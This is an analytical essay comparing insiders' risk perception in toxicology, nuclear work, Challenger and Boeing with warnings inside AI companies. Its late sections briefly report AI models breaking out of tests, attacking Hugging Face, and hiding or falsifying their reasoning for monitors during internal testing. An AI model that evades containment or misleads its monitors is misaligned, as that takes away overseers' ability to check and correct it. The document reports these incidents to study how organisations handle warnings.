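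A pledge to give money away weakens the simplest motive, wanting to be rich, but by less than the percentage pledged. Someone who gives away 80% of $10 million keeps $2 million, which is enough to make most people reluctant to resign. For a founder with billions, the pledge makes even less difference to daily life, because the remaining 20% is more than anyone can easily spend.

A pledge to donate shares can even give an employee a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to believe that her company should keep growing. If she plans to spend the money on malaria nets or AI safety research, she may feel that a higher share price saves lives. When Kokotajlo gave up his units, one commenter asked whether he could have done more good by keeping the money and donating it. The question is fair, but anyone with a generous plan for their shares could use the same reasoning to justify keeping quiet.

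The timing of the gift also matters. If an employee has promised to donate shares in ten years, the size of her gift will depend on how well the company does until then. If she gives vested shares to a charity that sells them immediately, neither of them has any further stake in those shares. Selling shares as they vest and putting the money into an index fund would remove most of the same pressure, even if she gave nothing away. Her unvested shares, her salary and her friends at work would still give her reasons to hope that the company is doing the right thing.

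## How do insiders in other dangerous industries see the danger?

People who work with a hazard are usually calmer about it than the public. Toxicologists worry less than the public about chemicals, and nuclear scientists worry less about radioactive waste. Some of this calm comes from knowing more, some from who chooses the job, and some from doing the job, though few studies can separate these causes. Frontier AI looks like an exception, because many insiders sound more frightened than outsiders. The nearest precedent is probably the Chicago scientists who helped build the atomic bomb.

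### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists often have to judge whether a chemical will harm people from tests on rats and mice, usually at much higher doses, which leaves a lot of room for opinion. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, summarises a 1992 study that asked the same questions of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The public tended to treat any exposure to a dangerous chemical as harmful, while the toxicologists cared about the dose. Among the toxicologists, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

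The gap was wide on one statement in particular: if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed, against 48.9% of academics and 52.7% of government staff. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, give these figures alongside a similar survey of the British Toxicology Society, which got 312 replies from 857 members. The British toxicologists also rated a more general statement about animal tests:

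| Share who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |
| A chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests more than academics did, but not when a test had found cancer. Their trust fell by 22 points in that case, compared with about 15 points among government toxicologists, who had no products to sell. Industry's drop could reflect motivated reasoning, since someone who doubts the method should doubt it whatever the result. But 85.5% of all respondents agreed that animal studies overestimate cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses, which is a legitimate scientific reason to doubt a cancer finding in particular. If government staff are a fair baseline, only about 7 points of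 industry's drop need an explanation specific to industry, and that difference could easily be chance, since only about 50 of the respondents worked for government.

Academics were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry staff to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, workplace chemicals, alcohol, nuclear reactors and suntanning. A chemical or drug company has an interest in the first three, but hardly any in suntanning. So at least part of the difference seems to arise because industry staff worry less about risks in general, which suggests a selection effect.

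Gender explains little of the gap between academics and industry staff. Women rated 27 of the 29 hazards higher than men did, and they made up 38.1% of the academics and 22.9% of the industry staff. But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to call something risky, their larger share among the academics would produce a gap of only 3 points.

Industry toxicologists may also have known more about the question, since they had more experience of testing chemicals and academics had done less risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded that separating the causes would require research designed for that purpose. When they gave respondents a summary of four animal studies of one chemical, only eight of the 312 matched the verdicts of the official US expert panel on all four, which suggests there was a lot of room for any of these influences. If specialists disagree this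 much about completed animal studies, employers could have at least as much influence on judgements about AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Where respondents worked also mattered, independently of their field. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than business consultants and those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

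*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, an earlier report by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues on what appears to be the same group, describes the method. The team wrote to members of a national scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico, and about two thirds replied, a far higher response rate than any of the AI surveys had. Of these scientists, 28% thought that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme" or "a lot of" risk, compared with 65% of the general public in the two states. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons for the federal government, paid for the survey.

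Comparing people within a field removes one selection effect, but a physicist who fears radioactive waste can still avoid working at a federal laboratory. The scientists answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the calmer ones became calm before or after they were hired. It does suggest that differences in views between employers don't depend on owning shares, since federal scientists had none. So if AI company staff are too relaxed about a risk, taking away their equity might not change that.

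### The weapons designers of Livermore

One way to separate selection from influence would be to send a frightened outsider to live among calm insiders and see whether the outsider's views change. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson came close to trying this on himself. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco, and in 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, to study the scientists who designed them at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He shared houses with laboratory staff, went to their churches and joined their singles' group. He also taped more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. But he couldn't watch secret work, so his book *Nuclear Rites* relies on interviews, as Yee (1998) notes in a review of the same name.

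MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that Gusterson found nuclear weapons scientists did not fear their weapons. Not all of them were hawks. *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002) describes one who had protested against the Vietnam War and finished his studies when physics jobs were scarce. He reasoned that conventional weapons actually kill people, whereas nuclear weapons save lives by deterring war. He may have been right, but having few other job offers also gave him a reason to believe it.

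Much of the designers' confidence came from testing. A leading designer might spend 18 months preparing for one underground explosion in Nevada and sleep badly for the last few weeks. If the bomb went off with the predicted force, he had evidence that he understood it. Gusterson told Dreifus he thought each success also taught the scientists, at a deep level, "I'm in control of this."

*Inside the Bomb Factory* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) reports that Gusterson thought this feeling of mastery carried over from the bomb to the whole system of deterrence. That doesn't follow, because a successful test is good evidence about the physics of a warhead but almost no evidence about whether a frightened president will launch one by mistake. An AI researcher whose model passes every safety test could similarly go from trusting the model to trusting what governments and rival companies will do with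 the technology.

The designers also used language that distanced them from the victims. Gusterson said in an interview with the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that they called a bomb a "device" and described burnt people as "carbonized". Jokes had some of the same effect. When Gusterson presented his research, one hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth and shook a rattle inside a goat's head every time Gusterson made a point. The joke mocked anthropologists, and laughing along was probably easier than asking whether Gusterson was right.

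Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to disturb this calm. Scientists couldn't discuss their projects at home, and one wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview. AI companies keep secrets too, but their staff can argue with anyone about whether AI could cause human extinction.

Selection also played a part. MIT Technology Review describes three scientists who had watched above-ground nuclear explosions. One found the sight impressive, another had misgivings ever afterwards, and the third was so terrified that he wet himself. He eventually stopped working on nuclear weapons, so the scientists who remained were slightly calmer as a group.

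But Gusterson changed too. He told Dreifus that he had "absorbed the weapons scientists' sense of ease with the bomb" and no longer had nightmares about nuclear war. He had started out opposed to the work and had no weapons job to protect, so neither selection nor pay explains the change well. However, this is only one case, and the Cold War ended while he was studying the laboratory, which gave everyone good reason to fear nuclear war less.

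### Silence at La Hague

Nuclear plant workers face a more personal danger than bomb designers, because the radiation can reach their own bodies. The anthropologist Zonabend (1993) studied workers and residents around the La Hague plant in Normandy, which reprocesses used nuclear fuel. Staff described dangerous jobs as housework, such as cleaning or making soup. The men didn't much like this image, and divided themselves into cautious "rentiers" (people who live off their investments) and bold "kamikazes". Zonabend found that workers and neighbours could admit that a nuclear catastrophe was possible while denying that it would ever happen to them.

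Boldness doesn't always come from denial, however. In *Les "kamikazes" du nucléaire*, Fournier (2000) analyses a story that a retired manager told him about a French nuclear site. A cable had come off a pulley in a heavily contaminated passage, which halted the plant at a cost of about a million francs a day. Crews were slowly cleaning their way in when, at about three one morning, a mechanic decided to finish the job. He and a radiation protection officer worked out how long he could stay. The mechanic took off the devices that recorded his dose, crawled along a beam and put the cable back. His manager reckoned he had received at least 500 millirem, against a limit of 100 a week, and quietly kept him away from radiation for five weeks.

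This man had estimated the danger before he accepted it. Fournier argues that calling such people kamikazes blames individual recklessness and draws attention away from how the organisation arranged the work. The manager insisted that nobody involved had got cancer, but this was weaker evidence than he thought. By the usual rule of thumb, a dose of 500 millirem adds about a 1 in 4,000 chance of fatal cancer, so he could have supervised hundreds of such repairs without seeing a death he could trace to one.

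Nuclear workers have sometimes spoken out about danger. GSIEN's *Electronucleaire Danger*, a pamphlet by scientists critical of nuclear power, credits a strike at La Hague in September 1976 with exposing design errors and risks to staff. For *Living on with Sellafield*, Bickerstaff (2022) interviewed 137 people who lived near the nuclear complex in north-west England. Most saw it as an ordinary part of the landscape, and many called it "the factory". Researchers have usually explained such calm by economic dependence, denial or familiarity. Bickerstaff thinks these explanations make residents seem too passive, because residents also challenged the industry in small, practical ways.

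These cases suggest that how people talk at work may not reflect what they believe. A worker may know the risk quite well, as Viscusi's research suggests, and still see no point in mentioning it every day.

### The scientists who wanted to warn Japan

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did much of the early research for the atomic bomb. Many scientists had joined the bomb project because they feared Hitler would get a bomb first, an early version of the race argument. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the work went on. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in late 1944 once it was clear there was no German bomb, is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience.

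By June 1945, the Chicago scientists had largely finished their part of the bomb project and had time to think about what would come next. That month, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race more likely and international control harder to achieve. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

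Franck's committee and Szilard's signatories had chosen to speak up, so a poll gives a better idea of what their colleagues thought. On 12 July 1945, four days before the first nuclear test, the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, asked 150 of its scientists how the United States should use the bomb:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
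| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The result depends heavily on what those 69 people thought "a military demonstration in Japan" meant. If they imagined an explosion over an empty bay, 83% of respondents wanted to show the weapon before using it on people. If they imagined bombing a military target, 61% supported an attack of some kind. The vague wording of "Pacing the Frontier" caused a similar problem.

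Still, only 13% wanted no military use of the bomb in the war. Most of these scientists wanted conditions on the use of their work rather than an end to it, much like the AI staff who want a way to slow down later. They also seem to have been more uneasy than the public, which is rare for the builders of a dangerous technology. In August, Gallup found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings, though the two polls asked different questions and the public had only just learned that the bomb existed.

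### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Insiders can also judge a danger accurately while their company says something else. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared the forecasts that the oil company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63% to 83% of the forecasts accurate. On average, the scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, which was about the actual rate, and their forecasts were at least as good as those of independent researchers.

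In public, Exxon stressed how uncertain climate science was. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation. Exxon's scientists published some of their work in journals, but anyone who judged the company's internal opinion by its executives' speeches would have badly misjudged it.

Working for an oil company doesn't seem to have biased these forecasts, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from AI company staff. But climate scientists could check their forecasts against well-understood physics and a long temperature record, while toxicologists had to extrapolate from rodents and mortgage bankers had to guess when a boom would end. Employers probably influence judgement most when the evidence leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as the evidence about AI catastrophe does.

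### Why do AI insiders sound more afraid?

Part of the contrast comes from how we learn what each group thinks. The toxicology surveys went to whole professional societies, but we hear about alarm at AI companies mainly from people who chose to resign, post or sign a letter. If we heard only from toxicologists who quit chemical companies in protest, toxicologists would sound frightened too. But this can't be the whole explanation, because it's hard to think of a chemical company chief executive who talks about catastrophe the way Dario Amodei does.

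Selection, meaning who joins and who stays, explains much of the rest. Livermore attracted physicists who were comfortable with bombs, and at least one who was uncomfortable left. Anthropic, by contrast, recruited early on from people who were already worried about AI. Selection explains less about the views of people like Stephanie Chan at Google, who kept being surprised by AI progress.

Her experience also suggests that AI developers can predict less about what they build than Livermore's bomb designers could. The designers predicted what a bomb would do and then watched it happen, which made them feel in control. AI models keep doing things their developers didn't predict, such as attacking Hugging Face. Repeated surprises should make developers less confident, whatever they believed when they were hired.

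Insiders may also be alarmed because they know more. Experts aren't always calmer than the public. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* cites a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower in polls. Radon is an invisible gas that seeps out of the ground, so most people worry about it only if someone tells them to. Outsiders can't see an unreleased AI model either. But knowledge alone can't explain the alarm, because AI experts with similar knowledge disagree enormously about the risk.

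It is hard to explain the fear as marketing, as some critics do, when staff sign letters anonymously or give up their shares. Still, fear of AI does a company little harm if its staff also accept the race argument. This argument holds that because AI is dangerous, a careful company should build it before a less careful one does. Exxon couldn't easily have argued that its product was overheating the planet and that it should therefore sell more of it before a less careful company did.

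The age of the industry may matter too. The Chicago scientists were thinking about a weapon that nobody had used, whereas Livermore's designers had lived with theirs for decades without a nuclear war. If AI companies follow the same path, fear will fade as staff get used to the technology and newcomers replace the founding generation. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though, and less fear wouldn't show that AI had become safer.

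Selection and surprise are the best-supported explanations, but the contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because the questions differ. The surveys asked toxicologists mainly about products already on sale, while AI staff usually give a p(doom) for future systems that any company might build. A fairer comparison would ask AI company employees and independent experts how likely each company's latest model is to cause serious harm. If employees rated their own company's model as safer than the experts did, and rivals' models as more dangerous, they would look much more like the industry toxicologists.

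## What happens to warnings raised inside an organisation?

An employee who notices a danger usually can't remove it herself. She has to tell a manager, and the warning reaches someone with the power to stop the work only if each manager in between passes it on. Before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, engineers argued against launching and their own managers overruled them. The officials in charge of the launch never learned about the argument. At AI companies, warnings seem more likely to reach the top, where leaders often say they agree but don't always change what the company does.

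### Nine years of damaged seals

The space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Two rubber O-rings at each joint, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. A leak could destroy the shuttle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

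In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, one in 1978 and one in 1979. Investigators found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

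Once the shuttle was flying, hot gas began to damage the rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, explains how NASA came to live with this. She calls the process the normalisation of deviance, and breaks it into a cycle:

1. A sign of possible danger appears.
2. Officials formally acknowledge it.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
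5. The shuttle flies.

If the shuttle comes back, the damage that officials have just accepted becomes the standard for judging the next damage. Nobody has to decide to lower the standard, and nobody compares the latest flight with what the designers originally expected. The O-rings went through the cycle several times:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why officials accepted it |
|---|---|---|
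| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Erosion shouldn't exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches gone |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past a primary ring, and heat on a backup | The exposure was brief, and there was a backup |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and an eroded backup | A weak leak test had missed a bad seal, and later tests would be stronger |

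The reasons were poor even at the time. The margin between 0.090 and 0.095 inches is less than 6%. Marshall had officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in December 1982, yet managers still relied on it in 1985. Erosion on the April 1985 flight was then nearly double the supposed maximum. The eroded ring was in a nozzle joint, and Marshall's managers went on trusting a similar calculation for the joints between booster sections. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told them that the failure of one calculation should have made them doubt the other.

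The stronger leak test itself contributed to the problem. Technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty that could later let hot gas reach the rubber. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect.

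After the April flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag that somebody had to address before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials above him didn't know the constraint existed.

In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. He told the Commission that he had said so, but "unfortunately, not to the right people".

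In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system, although his own team was still looking for a solution. He told the Commission he had done it "because I was asked to do it". Marshall's system listed the problem as closed five days before Challenger flew. Mulloy called that entry a mistake, but because of it nobody raised the constraint at the final reviews.

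### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiff, and the rings had to follow the moving metal within a fraction of a second of ignition. In a Thiokol laboratory test, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

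That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly explained that the coldest launch had left the worst soot behind a primary ring. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Lund nevertheless recommended against launching below 53°F.

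George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He said that if Thiokol invented a limit on the eve of a launch, the shuttle might not fly until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Boisjoly recalled that a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided to recommend launching. The Presidential Commission believed they did so to accommodate a major customer.

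Lund explained his change of mind differently. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready. That night, he testified, he and his colleagues slipped into trying to prove that they weren't, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The burden of proof had shifted during the half hour, though the evidence was the same. If a group thinks there is a 30% chance that a seal will fail, it can't prove either that launching is safe or that it will end in disaster, so the decision goes against whichever side has to supply the proof.

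The engineers had a stronger case than the one they presented. Both sides looked only at flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the flights without damage. In the joints between booster sections, heat had damaged rings on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. The stronger leak test could explain part of the pattern, since all four cold flights had it and many of the warm ones didn't. But among the 15 flights that had it, all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones were damaged, which chance would produce about once in 90 times.

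### Where the warning stopped

Under NASA's rules, launch decisions went up through four levels, from the contractor to Marshall, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and finally to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Early that evening, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager had suggested alerting Aldrich, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it.

When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he had felt "badly defeated" but thought managers had the right to decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing in person after the call. He told the NASA managers he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

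Shortly before midnight, Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Aldrich. They discussed the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, and didn't mention the O-rings. At about five in the morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and had resolved it. Nobody told Aldrich, Moore or the launch director about the concern. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

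Each level of management heard less of the warning about launching Challenger. NASA's managers heard the engineers' evidence but not the argument in Utah. Lucas heard that some people had been worried but not that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch, and the people above him didn't hear even that. After the seven crew members died, Lucas and the launch director both testified that they would have objected if they had known. They were probably sincere, but this is easy to believe about oneself in hindsight.

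Managers have to filter which problems they pass up. Mulloy pointed out that his level solved many problems that Aldrich never heard about, and Aldrich couldn't have run the programme otherwise. But even modest filtering compounds across levels. If a warning must pass through four people to reach the decision-maker, and each passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive, only about 41% (0.8⁴) will get through.

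### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000, he wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

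NASA's managers cited the agency's history of successful crewed flights, but the shuttle's record gave them almost no support. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and over 99.9% if the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 was right. Either group would therefore have expected a record like this. The partly burned rings were much better evidence, and they supported the engineers' figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

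Feynman was especially scornful of the officials' argument that flying was safe because the rings had a "safety factor of three". Hot gas had eaten a third of the way through a ring, and in tests a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep. He compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The designers hadn't meant the beam to crack, so a crack of any depth meant they didn't understand the bridge.

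Engineers also disagreed with each other. When Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, said 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to NASA's managers than to the consultant, much as industry toxicologists were less worried about chemicals than academic ones were. Feynman spoke informally with only a few people, so we can't tell how typical each figure was.

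### Did anyone break a rule?

Vaughan began her research thinking that Challenger was "a typical case of misconduct", as she told Columbia Magazine for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After months with the transcripts, she concluded that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules", according to Times Higher Education. In Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, for example, Vaughan argues that a waiver was a formal step in NASA's procedure, which the Commission misread as managers ignoring rules.

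Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, goes further and says that nobody broke a rule or knowingly risked lives. The managers followed their workplace's norms, which had drifted. If that's right, replacing them with more honest people would have achieved little, and an auditor checking whether staff followed procedure would have approved nearly every step.

The claim that nobody broke any rule is probably too strong. The Commission found that Marshall did not report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, although NASA required it. Aldrich also testified that Marshall and headquarters had discussed the seals without him in 1985, bypassing the documented channels. Vaughan's argument is more convincing about how NASA came to accept the seal damage, because officials followed the rules in each of those decisions.

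NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on most earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more people. The investigators found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. Vaughan saw a similar decision process in both accidents, although NASA had spent 17 years studying Challenger.

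### Pressure at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor on each triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, includes an internal Boeing survey supplied by a whistleblower. Boeing ran the survey in November 2016, while regulators were certifying the aircraft. It covered employees whom Boeing pays but who check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

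More than 520 people took part in the survey. Of the checkers who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it more than once. They blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead emphasised that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But someone may know where to complain and still feel pressed to approve a design. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved something unsafe as a result.

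One warning at Boeing did reach its most senior leaders. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping established steps, and asked for a temporary halt. The programme head agreed that quality came before schedule, but Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson took early retirement that August. After the first 737 MAX crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and then to every member of the board, who didn't reply. The second crash came less than three weeks after his letter to the board.

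Muilenburg said that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns and added quality checks. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash, so stopping the line might not have saved anyone. But Boeing's leaders couldn't have known that when they kept it running. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations.

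### Disputes at Google and OpenAI

The best-known early dispute over a warning at an AI company began in 2020, when Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a research paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru had helped write the paper, which described risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training text. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

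Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper was submitted for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it omitted research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. The paper later passed outside peer review, which suggests it wasn't obviously substandard, though conference reviewers don't assess whether a paper would embarrass an employer. Because Google controlled both the review and the right to publish, outsiders couldn't tell whether its objections were scientific or commercial.

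At OpenAI in November 2023, a warning reached people with the formal power to act on it, and they did. Ilya Sutskever later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman of lying to colleagues. On 17 November the board removed Altman, saying without further detail that he had not been "consistently candid". Within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

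Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's account rests on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap, because a board that can't rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety has reason to distrust him even if no particular product worries it. But the directors never published their evidence, so employees had to choose between supporting an unexplained decision and supporting a leader they knew.

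Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He went around his managers and shared it with some board members, and says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him, accusing him of leaking information in a document he had shown to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says that he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and that the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said that it appreciated his concerns and that they had not led to his departure.

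Both sides agree that he shared the document, but they dispute the motive, which outsiders can't determine. His worry was at least reasonable, since the New York Times later reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, his colleagues would have learned from his case that writing to the board was risky.

A tight schedule can also keep people from finding the problems they would have warned about. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automated tests may well save months of routine checking,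 but they are less likely to replace the time people need to think of new things to test.

### The fears of November 2026

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that more than two dozen sources had described worries inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

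Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also disagreed about whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use only. Several employees said executives did not understand how serious the risks had become, and people who knew the models well feared that those executives would put profit first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that staff are worried. Anthropic also rejected the idea that a dangerous model is harmless until customers can use it, which strengthens part of the warning.

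The article shows that these fears exist at both companies, but not how common they are. Some sources worked outside the companies, and readers can't tell how many of the rest had used the models and how many had only heard about them from colleagues. Readers also can't tell which executives the sources meant, or check whether a source has a grudge. The NASA record is much stronger because investigators could make named people answer questions and could compare their testimony with the documents.

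### Feedback, proof and leaders who agree

NASA recovered the boosters after nearly every flight and could measure the damage to the thousandth of an inch, but managers took each safe return as a reason to accept more damage. Boeing got very little feedback, since the 737 MAX's software became dangerous only when a sensor failed. AI companies get constant feedback from their models, mostly about small failures. A model that breaks out of a test without doing serious harm is in some ways like a partly burned O-ring, because both show that a system isn't behaving as its designers intended. OpenAI paused training after its models attacked Hugging Face, so it didn't treat that incident as normal, but it might respond differently to the tenth such incident if the first nine did little damage.

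NASA also had a rule that normally required the contractor to show that the boosters were safe. The rule broke down in one evening, but Lund could at least recognise afterwards that something had gone wrong. The AI cases show no such settled rule. Gebru had to satisfy reviewers who could block her paper without giving their names. OpenAI's directors could legally dismiss Altman without proving anything, but they couldn't keep the company together without persuading the staff. In the debate that Mills describes, a worried researcher may not know whether she has to show that a model is dangerous or somebody else has to show that it's safe.

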